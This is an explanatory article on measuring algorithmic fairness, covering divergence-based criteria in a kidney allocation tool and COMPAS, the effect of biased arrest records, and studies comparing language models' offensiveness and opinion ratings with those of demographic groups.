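Separation compares the scores of people with the same outcome, and averages over the outcomes:

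$$\sum_y P(y)\,KL\big(P(S \mid y, a)\,\|\,P(S \mid y, b)\big) = 0$$

Sufficiency compares the outcomes of people with the same score $s$:

$$KL\big(P(Y \mid s, a)\,\|\,P(Y \mid s, b)\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s$$

In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) had already used KL versions of all three for text classifiers. They compared each group with the whole population instead of with another group. This comparison makes a large group look less unusual than a small one, because the large group makes up most of the population.

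In the kidney study, $Y$ is whether the surgeon decides to transplant. This is an odd outcome to use for a tool that predicts waiting times and deaths, and the choice affects what the results mean.

### What the survey participants considered fair

In December 2023 the researchers recruited 85 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, 83 of whom passed an attention check. Each participant saw ten donors, with a table of ten potential recipients for each. Each table listed the recipients' age, race, gender, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the transplant centre. It also showed the tool's two predictions and the surgeon's actual decision for each recipient. Participants then rated the tool from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair) on how it treated older and younger recipients, women and men, and Black recipients and everyone else.

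Nobody asked them to choose between the three criteria. The researchers assumed that each person weighs the three divergences in some proportion, and searched for the weights that best reproduced the ratings:

| | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, divergence | 0.09 | 0.13 | 4.10 |
| Separation, divergence | 0.30 | 0.23 | 3.66 |
| Sufficiency, divergence | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
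| Weight on independence | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Weight on separation | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Weight on sufficiency | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Estimated rating | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Separation has the largest weight for race and age, and sufficiency has the largest for gender. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that participants strongly preferred these two criteria to independence and judged the tool fair by gender and race but unfair by age. But the preference is strong only for race, since three equally popular criteria would each have a weight of 0.33.

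The ratings of 7, 7 and 1 are estimates from the fitted model, not averages of people's answers. The model rescales the three divergences relative to one another before combining them, so a tool with all three divergences ten times as large would get the same estimated rating. In simulations with participants split evenly between the criteria, the favourite criterion changed from one run to the next. The sample of recipients is also small. Surgeons gave kidneys to between 10 and 20 of the 100 recipients, and only a quarter of the 100 were Black, so part of the separation figure for race probably depends on a few people.

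The divergence by age is large because older patients are more likely to die while they wait, and age is one of the inputs to the mortality prediction. The researchers regard the disparity as medically justified and advise the network to explain it to the public. The disparity remains when comparing patients whose surgeons made the same decision. If a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old both go without a kidney, the older patient is still more likely to die, so accurate predictions will differ. To check whether the tool makes larger errors for one group, an auditor would need data on actual deaths and waiting times, the outcomes it predicts.

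### A score that passes one criterion and fails another

Even when the right outcome is used, a score can satisfy separation but not sufficiency. Suppose the outcome occurs for 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. In both groups, the score is high for 80% of the people who have the outcome and for 20% of those who do not.

| Per 100 people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 30 | 50 |
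| High score and have the outcome | 24 | 40 |
| High score without the outcome | 14 | 10 |
| High score in total | 38 | 50 |
| Share of high scorers who have the outcome | 63% | 80% |
| Share of low scorers who have the outcome | 10% | 20% |

Independence fails, with a KL divergence of about 0.03 between the groups' scores. Separation holds exactly, because people with the same outcome are equally likely to get a high score in either group. Sufficiency fails, because people with high scores have a 63% chance of the outcome in group 1 and 80% in group 2. A decision maker who treats all high scores alike will therefore overestimate the risk for group 1 or underestimate it for group 2.

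The outcome data show that the whole 12-point gap between 38% and 50% comes from the base rates.

### How much divergence the base rates can explain

KL divergence has a convenient property for this problem, called the chain rule. The divergence between two groups' joint distributions of score and outcome splits into a part for one variable and an average part for the other, given the first. The auditor can start with either variable:

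$$\underbrace{KL(S)}_{\text{independence}} + \underbrace{KL(Y \mid S)}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \underbrace{KL(Y)}_{\text{base rates}} + \underbrace{KL(S \mid Y)}_{\text{separation}}$$

Here $KL(S)$ is the divergence between the groups' scores, and $KL(S \mid Y)$ is the average divergence between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome. Both averages use the frequencies in the first group. In the example, the equation is 0.029 + 0.053 = 0.082 + 0.

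None of the terms can be negative, so leaving out sufficiency gives an upper limit:

$$KL(S) \le KL(Y) + KL(S \mid Y)$$

The divergence in scores cannot exceed the divergence in base rates plus the average divergence given the outcome. The same relation follows from two formulas in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (Hertweck and Räz, 2021). The formulas use mutual information, which is the average KL divergence of each group from the whole population. Hertweck and Räz call the base-rate term "legacy" because changing the score cannot affect it. In their experiments on three standard datasets, training a model for independence also improved separation, and vice versa, but training for sufficiency did not improve separation. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) adds that at least one of the three measures (for independence,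 separation and sufficiency) must be above zero whenever the score and the outcome together carry any information about a person's group.

An auditor can use the limit without knowing any individual's outcome, because it requires only the score distributions and the two base rates. These can come from different sources if they describe the same population. If the scores diverge more than the base rates do, people with the same outcome must be getting different scores, and the separation term is at least as large as the excess. Suppose 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 had high scores. The divergence would be 0.33, and the base rates could account for at most 0.08 of that.

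The test can show that people with the same outcome are scored differently, but it can't rule this out. If 30% of the people in group 2 without the outcome got high scores, instead of 20%, they would get undeserved high scores one and a half times as often as their counterparts in group 1. But the divergence in scores would be 0.058, still below the 0.082 divergence in outcomes. The auditor also has to check which group gets high scores more often. If the shares in the example were reversed, with high scores for 50% of group 1 and 38% of group 2, the divergence would again be 0.03 and the score would pass, even though the group with the lower base rate would get high scores more often.

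The limit also depends on how the outcomes are weighted. Telukunta and colleagues weight each outcome by its frequency in the two groups combined, and Orgad and Belinkov add up the divergences without weighting them, so the limit does not apply directly to either paper's separation figures.

### COMPAS at every cut-off

The best-known dispute about base rates concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS,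 replied that similar shares of Black and white defendants with high-risk ratings had reoffended.

ProPublica was right that separation failed, and Northpointe was right that a version of sufficiency held. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) explains why each property matters. Without sufficiency, the same score means different things for different groups. When separation fails, people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, although they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". No score can satisfy both unless base rates are equal or predictions are perfect.

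ProPublica's percentages depend on where it drew the line between low and high risk. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, who work at the German credit bureau Schufa, compared the groups at every cut-off instead. One of their measures is the Wasserstein distance between the scores of people with the same outcome, divided by the length of the scale, which treats all cut-offs as equally likely. The other, which they call standardized, draws the cut-off at random from the scores that people actually received:

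$$\int |F_a(s) - F_b(s)|\, f(s)\, ds$$

Here $f$ is the density of scores in the whole population. The result is the same as replacing each score with its percentile rank and then calculating the Wasserstein distance. For sufficiency, they average the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants with the same score. On the same 7,214 defendants, they found:

| Black and white defendants compared | Standardized | Not standardized | Who had the advantage |
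|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of those without a new arrest | 0.161 | 0.152 | White defendants at every cut-off |
| Scores of those with a new arrest | 0.154 | 0.163 | White defendants at every cut-off |
| Rearrest rates at the same score | 0.034 | 0.037 | Mostly Black defendants |

Among defendants without a new arrest, Black defendants were on average 16 percentage points less likely than white defendants to fall on the low-risk side of a cut-off drawn this way. The result in the last row could easily be due to chance, so the results support both ProPublica and Northpointe.

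White defendants had the advantage at every cut-off, so the Wasserstein distance equals the mean gap. Comparing average scores (or average ranks, for the standardized version) among people with the same outcome would have shown the same disparity. The result for COMPAS depended much more on which people the auditor compared than on the choice between means and whole distributions.

Becker and colleagues also used a third kind of measure, comparing how well COMPAS distinguished future reoffenders from other defendants within each group. The groups differed by only 0.016, so this measure did not reveal the problem. As in Vogel and colleagues' bank example, ranking people equally well within each group did not prevent unequal treatment at a shared cut-off.

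### What standardizing gains and loses

The ordinary Wasserstein distance changes when a model reports scores on a different scale, such as log-odds instead of probabilities. A company could therefore hide a disparity by stretching the parts of the scale where groups are similar and shrinking the parts where they differ. The standardized distance prevents this and makes scores with different ranges comparable. If two groups make up the whole population and their curves do not cross, the standardized distance is half the rank-biserial correlation, the measure that best predicted selection in the résumé test.

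The standardized Wasserstein distance doesn't reflect the size of the score differences. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.51, and those of an equally large group between 0.51 and 0.52. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but the standardized one is 0.5, the largest value possible for two groups of equal size. The standardized distance is the better description for an employer who takes the top of the list, while the ordinary one is better for a lender who turns estimated default risks into interest rates. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) likewise recommends the standardized version mainly for bias in rank order. *findr* (2026), a method for credit scoring, uses the ordinary distance during training and lets the lender apply it to all borrowers or separately to those who defaulted and those who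 did not.

Standardizing also gives more weight to the cut-offs where most people's scores lie, whether or not anyone would use them. In the Adult census data, where most predicted chances of a high income are low, this changes which women appear worse off. For a simple model that included sex among its inputs, Becker and colleagues found these gaps between men and women:

| Adult data | Standardized | Not standardized |
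|---|---|---|
| People who earn more than $50,000 | 0.107 | 0.161 |
| People who earn $50,000 or less | 0.164 | 0.118 |

### The accounting identity

If separation and sufficiency cannot both hold, an auditor may want to know how much unfairness is unavoidable. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for yes/no outcomes. The score has to be calibrated for the population as a whole, so that of all the people with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome. Then

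$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(b \mid Y{=}1) - P(b \mid Y{=}0)\big].$$

Imbalance adds up the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration adds up the differences between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Both sums give more weight to outcomes or scores that are common and have a good mix of both groups. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). The term in brackets is group $b$'s share of people with the outcome minus its share of people without it.

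The example with base rates of 30% and 50% shows how this works. If the groups are equally large, a high score corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for the population as a whole and a low score to 0.14. A developer who objects to the failure of sufficiency could give each group its own probabilities instead:

| | Same probabilities for both groups | Separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| High score, group 1 and group 2 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.63, 0.80 |
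| Low score, group 1 and group 2 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Mean squared error | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0325 | 0 |
| Imbalance | 0 | 0.0315 |

The correction makes every score mean the same thing in both groups, but it turns nearly all of the miscalibration into imbalance. Among people who will not have the outcome, the average score is 0.20 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 2. ProPublica criticized COMPAS for the same pattern. The total falls by only 3% because the predictions are only slightly more accurate.

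Elzayn and Goldin found the same trade-off in models they trained on the COMPAS data. Giving a model more information about defendants made it more accurate and reduced total unfairness. Established fairness methods tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, and to raise the total because they made the predictions worse. Better predictions are therefore the only way to reduce the total for a given population, although a developer may still have good reasons to prefer one kind of unfairness to another.

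A small total does not prove fairness, because the differences keep their signs and a disadvantage at one score can cancel an advantage at another. The same can happen in a mean gap, but the terms in the KL equation cannot cancel in this way.

The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as a waiting time. In an example by Elzayn and Goldin, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, so its average outcome is much higher than the other group's. Both kinds of unfairness are still zero, as long as group membership depends only on which half a person is in.

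### Arrests and surgeons' decisions as the truth

There is a strong argument for comparing groups only after accounting for outcomes. In the example, a perfect score would be high for exactly 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, a divergence of 0.082, while the imperfect score had a divergence of 0.029. An auditor who looked only for the smallest divergence between the groups' scores would prefer the less accurate one. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that when groups have different base rates, any score close enough to the best possible predictor must also have different group averages. Becker and colleagues therefore consider independence an unintuitive measure of fairness in most cases.

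Critics reply that the base rates may be wrong, because the data record arrests while courts want to predict crimes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests, so the objection is much stronger for drug offences than for violent ones.

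Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many missing arrests it would take to overturn the findings about COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that the records of Black defendants were complete but that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. In the original data, Black and white defendants with the same score did not have significantly different rearrest rates. Northpointe's defence is fragile because 20 undetected white reoffenders would make the difference significant if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10, and 30 would be enough if their scores were less concentrated.

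ProPublica's finding is more robust. If 12% of all white defendants were undetected reoffenders, the true reoffending rates of the two groups would be equal, but for most ways of distributing these people over the scores, the gaps in error rates would be larger than the recorded ones. For instance, undetected white reoffenders with low scores are further cases in which COMPAS underestimated a white defendant's risk. Fogliato and colleagues prove that accounting for missing arrests of this kind cannot shrink both of ProPublica's gaps at once.

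Missing arrests can also make a score look biased when it is not. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a score that Fogliato and colleagues built seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. The apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

The chain-rule limit has the same weakness, because it allows any divergence that matches the recorded base rates. Suppose the recorded rates in the example are 30% and 50%, but the true rate in group 1 is 40%. The divergence between the true base rates is then only 0.02, less than the 0.03 between the scores, so people with the same true outcome must be getting different scores. An auditor who doubts the records can repeat the calculation with several plausible base rates and report where the conclusion changes. In this example, it changes once the true rate in group 1 rises above 38%.

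Biased records affect the model as well as the audit. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since each was more likely to lead to an arrest, but is more likely to be arrested again. In their simulation, adding the neighbourhood to a model always improved its predictions of arrests, but made its predictions of offending worse when the neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

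*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues further that if rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending, a fairness constraint that makes predictions of rearrest less accurate should not make predictions of reoffending less accurate, because it corrects the error in the records. This holds only if the constraint happens to match the size and direction of that error. If two groups' true rates differ by five points but the records show a difference of ten, equalizing their scores replaces a five-point overstatement of the difference with a five-point understatement.

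Some outcomes, such as missed court dates, depend less on the police, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, places more confidence in studies that predict them. But a score that predicts missed court dates does not measure how dangerous a defendant is, and nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have appeared. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that collecting the outcomes needed for a complete test would often be unethical, because it would mean releasing people who might be dangerous or leaving patients untreated.

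The kidney study has a version of each problem. Surgeons' decisions may reflect the biases that the audit is meant to find. Telukunta and colleagues cite research in which non-frail women on dialysis were more likely than non-frail men to be labelled frail, which lowered their chances of joining the waiting list. If surgeons make similar mistakes and the tool's predictions match their decisions, separation and sufficiency could both hold. Death on the waiting list would be a better outcome to measure, but the records cannot show how long a patient who received a kidney would have survived without it.

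## Offensiveness ratings: judging models against each group's own answers

The kidney and crime cases had recorded outcomes, though these could be wrong. There is no outcome to record for whether a comment is offensive, and people's opinions differ partly along demographic lines. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black participants tended to rate the same comment as more offensive, and the same email as more polite, than other participants did. Researchers and companies now often use language models instead of people to rate such texts. To check whose opinions a model reproduces, an auditor can use each group's ratings as the reference distribution.

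Comparing a model's answers across groups doesn't show whether they match each group's real answers. Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, had four models answer a question about Covid vaccination as people with various demographic profiles. For the model Galactica, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between racial groups was zero to four decimal places. Real Americans' answers to the same question differed by race, so Galactica failed to reproduce a real difference, yet an auditor looking for equal treatment would have preferred it to the other models.

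### One comment and eight raters

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 human raters. The raters had made 43,402 judgements of 7,210 texts, about six per text, rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on a five-point scale. The models received the same questions with five lettered answers, and the study used the probabilities of the five letters as each model's rating distribution. It asked each question with a neutral prompt and again with a profile that gave the rater's gender, age, race or education, or two of these.

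Their example is a Reddit comment that complains about men making laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 70B, neutral prompt | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama 70B, man's profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
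| Llama 70B, woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

When the 1-to-5 ratings are rescaled evenly to run from 0 to 1, the average is 0.375 for both sexes. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), an earlier study of some of the same ratings, used group averages as its reference, so it would have given the men and women here the same target. But the men's ratings cluster at 2 and 3 while the women's split towards the ends, and the Wasserstein distance between them is one point on the original scale.

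Eight people are too few to establish that men and women in general see this comment differently. There are 35 ways to divide these eight ratings into two groups of four, and in 23 of them the distance between the groups is at least one point. The example is still good evidence that averages can hide a difference. The study's results are averages over thousands of texts, most with similarly few raters per group.

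### KL on an ordered scale

Occhipinti and colleagues reject KL divergence because it treats the five ratings as unordered labels. To see the problem, suppose 80% of a group rate a comment 1, and 5% choose each of the other ratings. One model puts 80% on a rating of 2 and another puts 80% on 5, with 5% on every other rating in both cases. With the group first, the KL divergence is the same for both models:

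$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.8} = 2.08$$

| | Model that favours 2 | Model that favours 5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Total variation distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Bounded score | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The first model is one step off for most of the group, and the second is four steps off. Only the last two rows distinguish them. The bounded score comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who devised it for opinion surveys. It divides the Wasserstein distance by the largest value possible on a scale with $K$ answers and subtracts the result from 1:

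$$s = 1 - \frac{W}{K-1}$$

The score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when everyone in the group chooses one end of the scale and the model's entire predicted distribution is at the other.

KL also works poorly with groups of four. One of the four women rated the comment 5. Llama, when given a woman's profile, assigned that rating a probability of less than 0.5%. Her rating adds at least 0.98 to the KL divergence of the women's ratings from the model's.

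Occhipinti and colleagues contrast the bounded score with the average, which assumes equal steps between ratings. But the score makes the same assumption.

KL is a reasonable choice for unordered answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, used it to compare models with US census data because most of their questions had unordered answers. Opinion surveys often mix ordered answers with unordered ones, such as "don't know". Santurkar and colleagues excluded refusals when calculating the distance and placed answers such as "neither" at the average position of the other answers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, instead used a Jensen-Shannon distance, which can include "don't know" without assigning it a position but ignores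 the order of the other answers.

### Whose answers a neutral prompt matches

Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 questions from US polls by the Pew Research Center and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. With a neutral prompt, every model was further from the overall population than the least typical of the 60 groups was. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, were closest to moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's models trained further on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The differences between groups were small. For example, OpenAI's base model ada scored 0.833 for people earning less than $30,000 and 0.807 for those earning $100,000 or more.

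Durmus and colleagues did the same for countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys and one of Anthropic's models. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions. Across all three tasks, models given a neutral prompt matched White and college-educated raters best. The average score was higher for White than for Black raters, by 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned models. Multiplied by four, these gaps are about 0.36 and 0.19 steps on the five-point scale. Average scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

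This pattern doesn't hold for every task. On offensiveness, the White-Black gap in instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, and three of the twelve models matched White raters no better than Black ones. The education result was reversed, and nine of the twelve models were closest to people with a high-school education or less. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in opinions, where models that leaned liberal overall matched conservatives on religion. An auditor therefore has to test a neutral prompt on the kind of question the model will answer.

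### How a flat prediction earns a high score

The bounded score can also reward a model for spreading its prediction over the scale. A prediction that gives each rating 20% contains no information about the comment or the people who rated it, but it does well in the example:

| Prediction | Score against the men | Score against the women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, neutral prompt | 0.76 | 0.64 |
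| Llama 70B, profile of the same sex | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 20% on every rating | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The flat prediction scores better than both of Llama's predictions for the women. The women's ratings are more scattered than the men's, which is the only reason the flat prediction also seems to represent women better than men.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this artefact explains much of what the opinion surveys found. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, and all the models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, base models gave every answer nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census data than to an equal split on only 6 questions. Each model therefore appeared to represent whichever groups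 had the most evenly spread answers.

The surveys used by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues showed the same pattern. Low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whom base models had seemed to represent best, had the most evenly spread answers among the income, political and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital status groups. These results are strong evidence that a base model's score does not indicate whose writing it learned from.

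The objection applies less to the instruction-tuned models in the newer study, because their predictions are rarely flat. They averaged 0.27 on a measure of spread that runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split, while base models averaged 0.92. A preference for the letter A also seems unlikely to explain the results. Occhipinti and colleagues kept the ratings in a fixed order, but the models gave the first one an average probability of 27.5%, below its 32.3% share of human ratings.

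The number of raters can create the same artefact. Suppose Black and White people have identical opinions of a comment, and half of each group would rate it 2 and the other half 4. If many White people rate it, a flat prediction scores 0.85 against their ratings. If only one Black person rates it, the reference is a single 2 or a single 4, and the same prediction scores 0.65. The 0.20 gap is due entirely to the number of raters. Many of the texts had only one Black or one Asian rater.

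Occhipinti and colleagues used two controls:

- **Density matching** keeps one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, so that every group has an equally narrow reference. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random draws.
- **Mode accuracy** gives a model credit only if its most probable rating is also the group's most common one, so a model gains nothing from spreading its prediction.

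Under both controls, most of the gaps in base models shrank considerably and a few reversed. The larger of the two headline figures, 0.089, therefore mostly reflects how many people rated each text. In instruction-tuned models, density matching reduced the gap between White and Black raters, but the gap stayed positive in every model. The racial gaps were mostly larger than before under mode accuracy. The researchers conclude that the order of the groups is real for these models, but the size of the gaps partly reflects the data.

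Even this conclusion is slightly too strong, because each control leaves part of the problem in place. With one rating per group, a group whose members disagree is harder to match. If half of a group choose 2 and half choose 4, a perfect prediction scores only 0.75 against one random member, whereas it would score 1 for a unanimous group. Mode accuracy still uses all the available raters, and the most common rating among ten people is more stable than the rating of one. Combining the controls would remove both the difference in rater numbers and the advantage of flat predictions, but not the effect of disagreement within a group.

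Independent evidence supports the gap between White and Black raters. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human ratings from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Both models agreed more with White than with Black raters in all five datasets. No other demographic difference was consistent across datasets, and some changed direction.

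They also tested what predicted whether a model and an individual rater chose the same label. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset explained very little, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of explanatory power from 0 to 1) of 0.015. The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they added the label, how contested the text was, how strict the rater was and how closely the rater agreed with others in the same group. With all of these included, the odds of agreement were still about 11% lower for Black raters than for White raters. This analysis treats each rating separately, so the number of raters per text cannot produce this difference the way it can with the bounded score.

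Alipour and colleagues measured how contested a text was by the KL divergence of its labels from an even split. This measure ignores the order of the labels.

### What adding a profile changes

To measure the effect of a profile, Occhipinti and colleagues score the model's predictions with and without it against the same group's ratings, and subtract:

$$\Delta s = s_{\text{profile}} - s_{\text{neutral}}$$

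A positive result means the profile moved the model's ratings closer to the group's. Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five, and the average effect was close to zero. Larger instruction-tuned models matched human raters better, but size made no difference to how much a profile helped.

The average effect was nearly zero, but its direction differed between groups. In instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match with men, White raters and people with a high-school or college education, and worsened it for women, Asian and Black raters and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was 0.033, for Black raters. Most of the losses came from offensiveness ratings, where the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, the match did not worsen for any minority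 group.

Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as a shift towards majority groups and away from minority groups. That fits the results for race well but those for education poorly, since people with graduate degrees are not usually considered disadvantaged. The gains also depended on the prompt's wording. In a second version, an interview in which the rater states the profile in the first person, profiles made the match worse for all 16 groups, including White raters. The harm to Black raters is therefore better supported than the gains.

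The researchers attribute the harm to stereotypes. On offensiveness, Black raters averaged 0.052 above the overall human mean on a 0-to-1 scale, but a Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by 0.080. A woman's profile raised them by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. Durmus and colleagues had found a more extreme case in their survey. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% with a neutral prompt and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond.

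However, a change in score depends on the model's ratings under the neutral prompt. Suppose a comment gets an average rating of 0.40 from everyone and 0.45 from Black raters, while a model with a neutral prompt gives it 0.50. If a Black profile raises the model's average by 0.05, it reproduces the group difference exactly, but the new average of 0.55 is further from Black raters' average than before, so the score will probably fall.

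The reverse happened with politeness. The models' average rating with a neutral prompt was 0.38, far below the human average of 0.58, so almost any upward shift brought them closer. Profiles improved the scores even though only 5 of 11 moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average.

Comparing two profiles with each other largely removes the neutral prompt from the calculation. The table does this with the shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues report. The figures are approximate, because the groups did not all rate the same texts:

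| Difference in average rating | Human raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |

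The offensiveness ratings support the explanation by stereotypes. Instruction-tuned models exaggerated the difference between Black and White raters by half and added a difference between women and men that the human ratings do not contain. The results for Asian raters support it less. Occhipinti and colleagues report that an Asian profile raised politeness ratings when it should have lowered them, but a White profile raised them even more. The difference between the two profiles therefore has the right direction and nearly the right size, and the increase under the Asian profile came from a general upward shift.

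A neutral prompt is thus a useful baseline for measuring what a profile changes, but it does not show what the ratings should be. Even as a baseline it is imperfect, because any extra text in a prompt can shift a model's answers. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) therefore also used placebo profiles, such as a rater who lives in house number 5. Comparing against a placebo separates the effect of a demographic detail from the effect of having any profile at all. Occhipinti and colleagues did not include a placebo condition, though one could have helped explain the general upward shift.

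### Baselines a model should beat

Later studies of simulated survey answers have compared models with simple guesses. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. Its score is 100 for a perfect prediction and averages 0 for an even split over the possible answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Instruction tuning improved predictions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided, as one would expect if tuning concentrates predictions on fewer answers.

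This score corrects for flat predictions on average, but not in comparisons between groups. For each question and group, it divides the total variation distance between the prediction $Q$ and the human answers $P$ by the average distance between human answers and an even split $U$ in the whole dataset:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{\text{average } TV(P,U)}\right)$$

Suppose this average is 0.4. An even split then scores 50 for a group whose answers are 0.2 away from it and −50 for a group whose answers are 0.6 away. An auditor who ranked groups by this score would see the same artefact as before.

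A baseline that is harder to beat uses the average of all the groups' answers as the prediction for every group. In the Reddit comment example, the pooled ratings of all eight people score 0.88 against both the men and the women. That is far better than Llama's 0.67 with a woman's profile and nearly as good as its 0.91 with a man's. The pooled ratings benefit from including the answers they predict, but they contain no information about how the sexes differ.

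da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, applied this baseline to questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust from the World Values Survey. They divided respondents from five countries into more than 600 demographic groups and tested models including GPT-5.6 Terra, some of them after extra training on German or Mexican survey answers. They counted each combination of model, question and method of asking separately. The baseline matched or beat the model in 157 of 164 cases.

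The median bounded score was still high, at 0.83. To test whether the models captured differences between groups, da Silva and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of groups, once from the human answers and once from the model's, and then correlated the two sets of distances. The median correlation was only 0.06. In nine cases, a model without the extra training exaggerated the differences between groups, but the correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of them. A high score against each group's answers can therefore come from predicting the overall average well, without any information about which groups differ.

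The way researchers obtain a model's distribution also matters. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women would answer. They compared the probabilities of the answer letters with percentages that the model wrote out. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers, where lower is better:

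| Prediction | Distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, percentages written out | 0.229 |
| Even split | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 |

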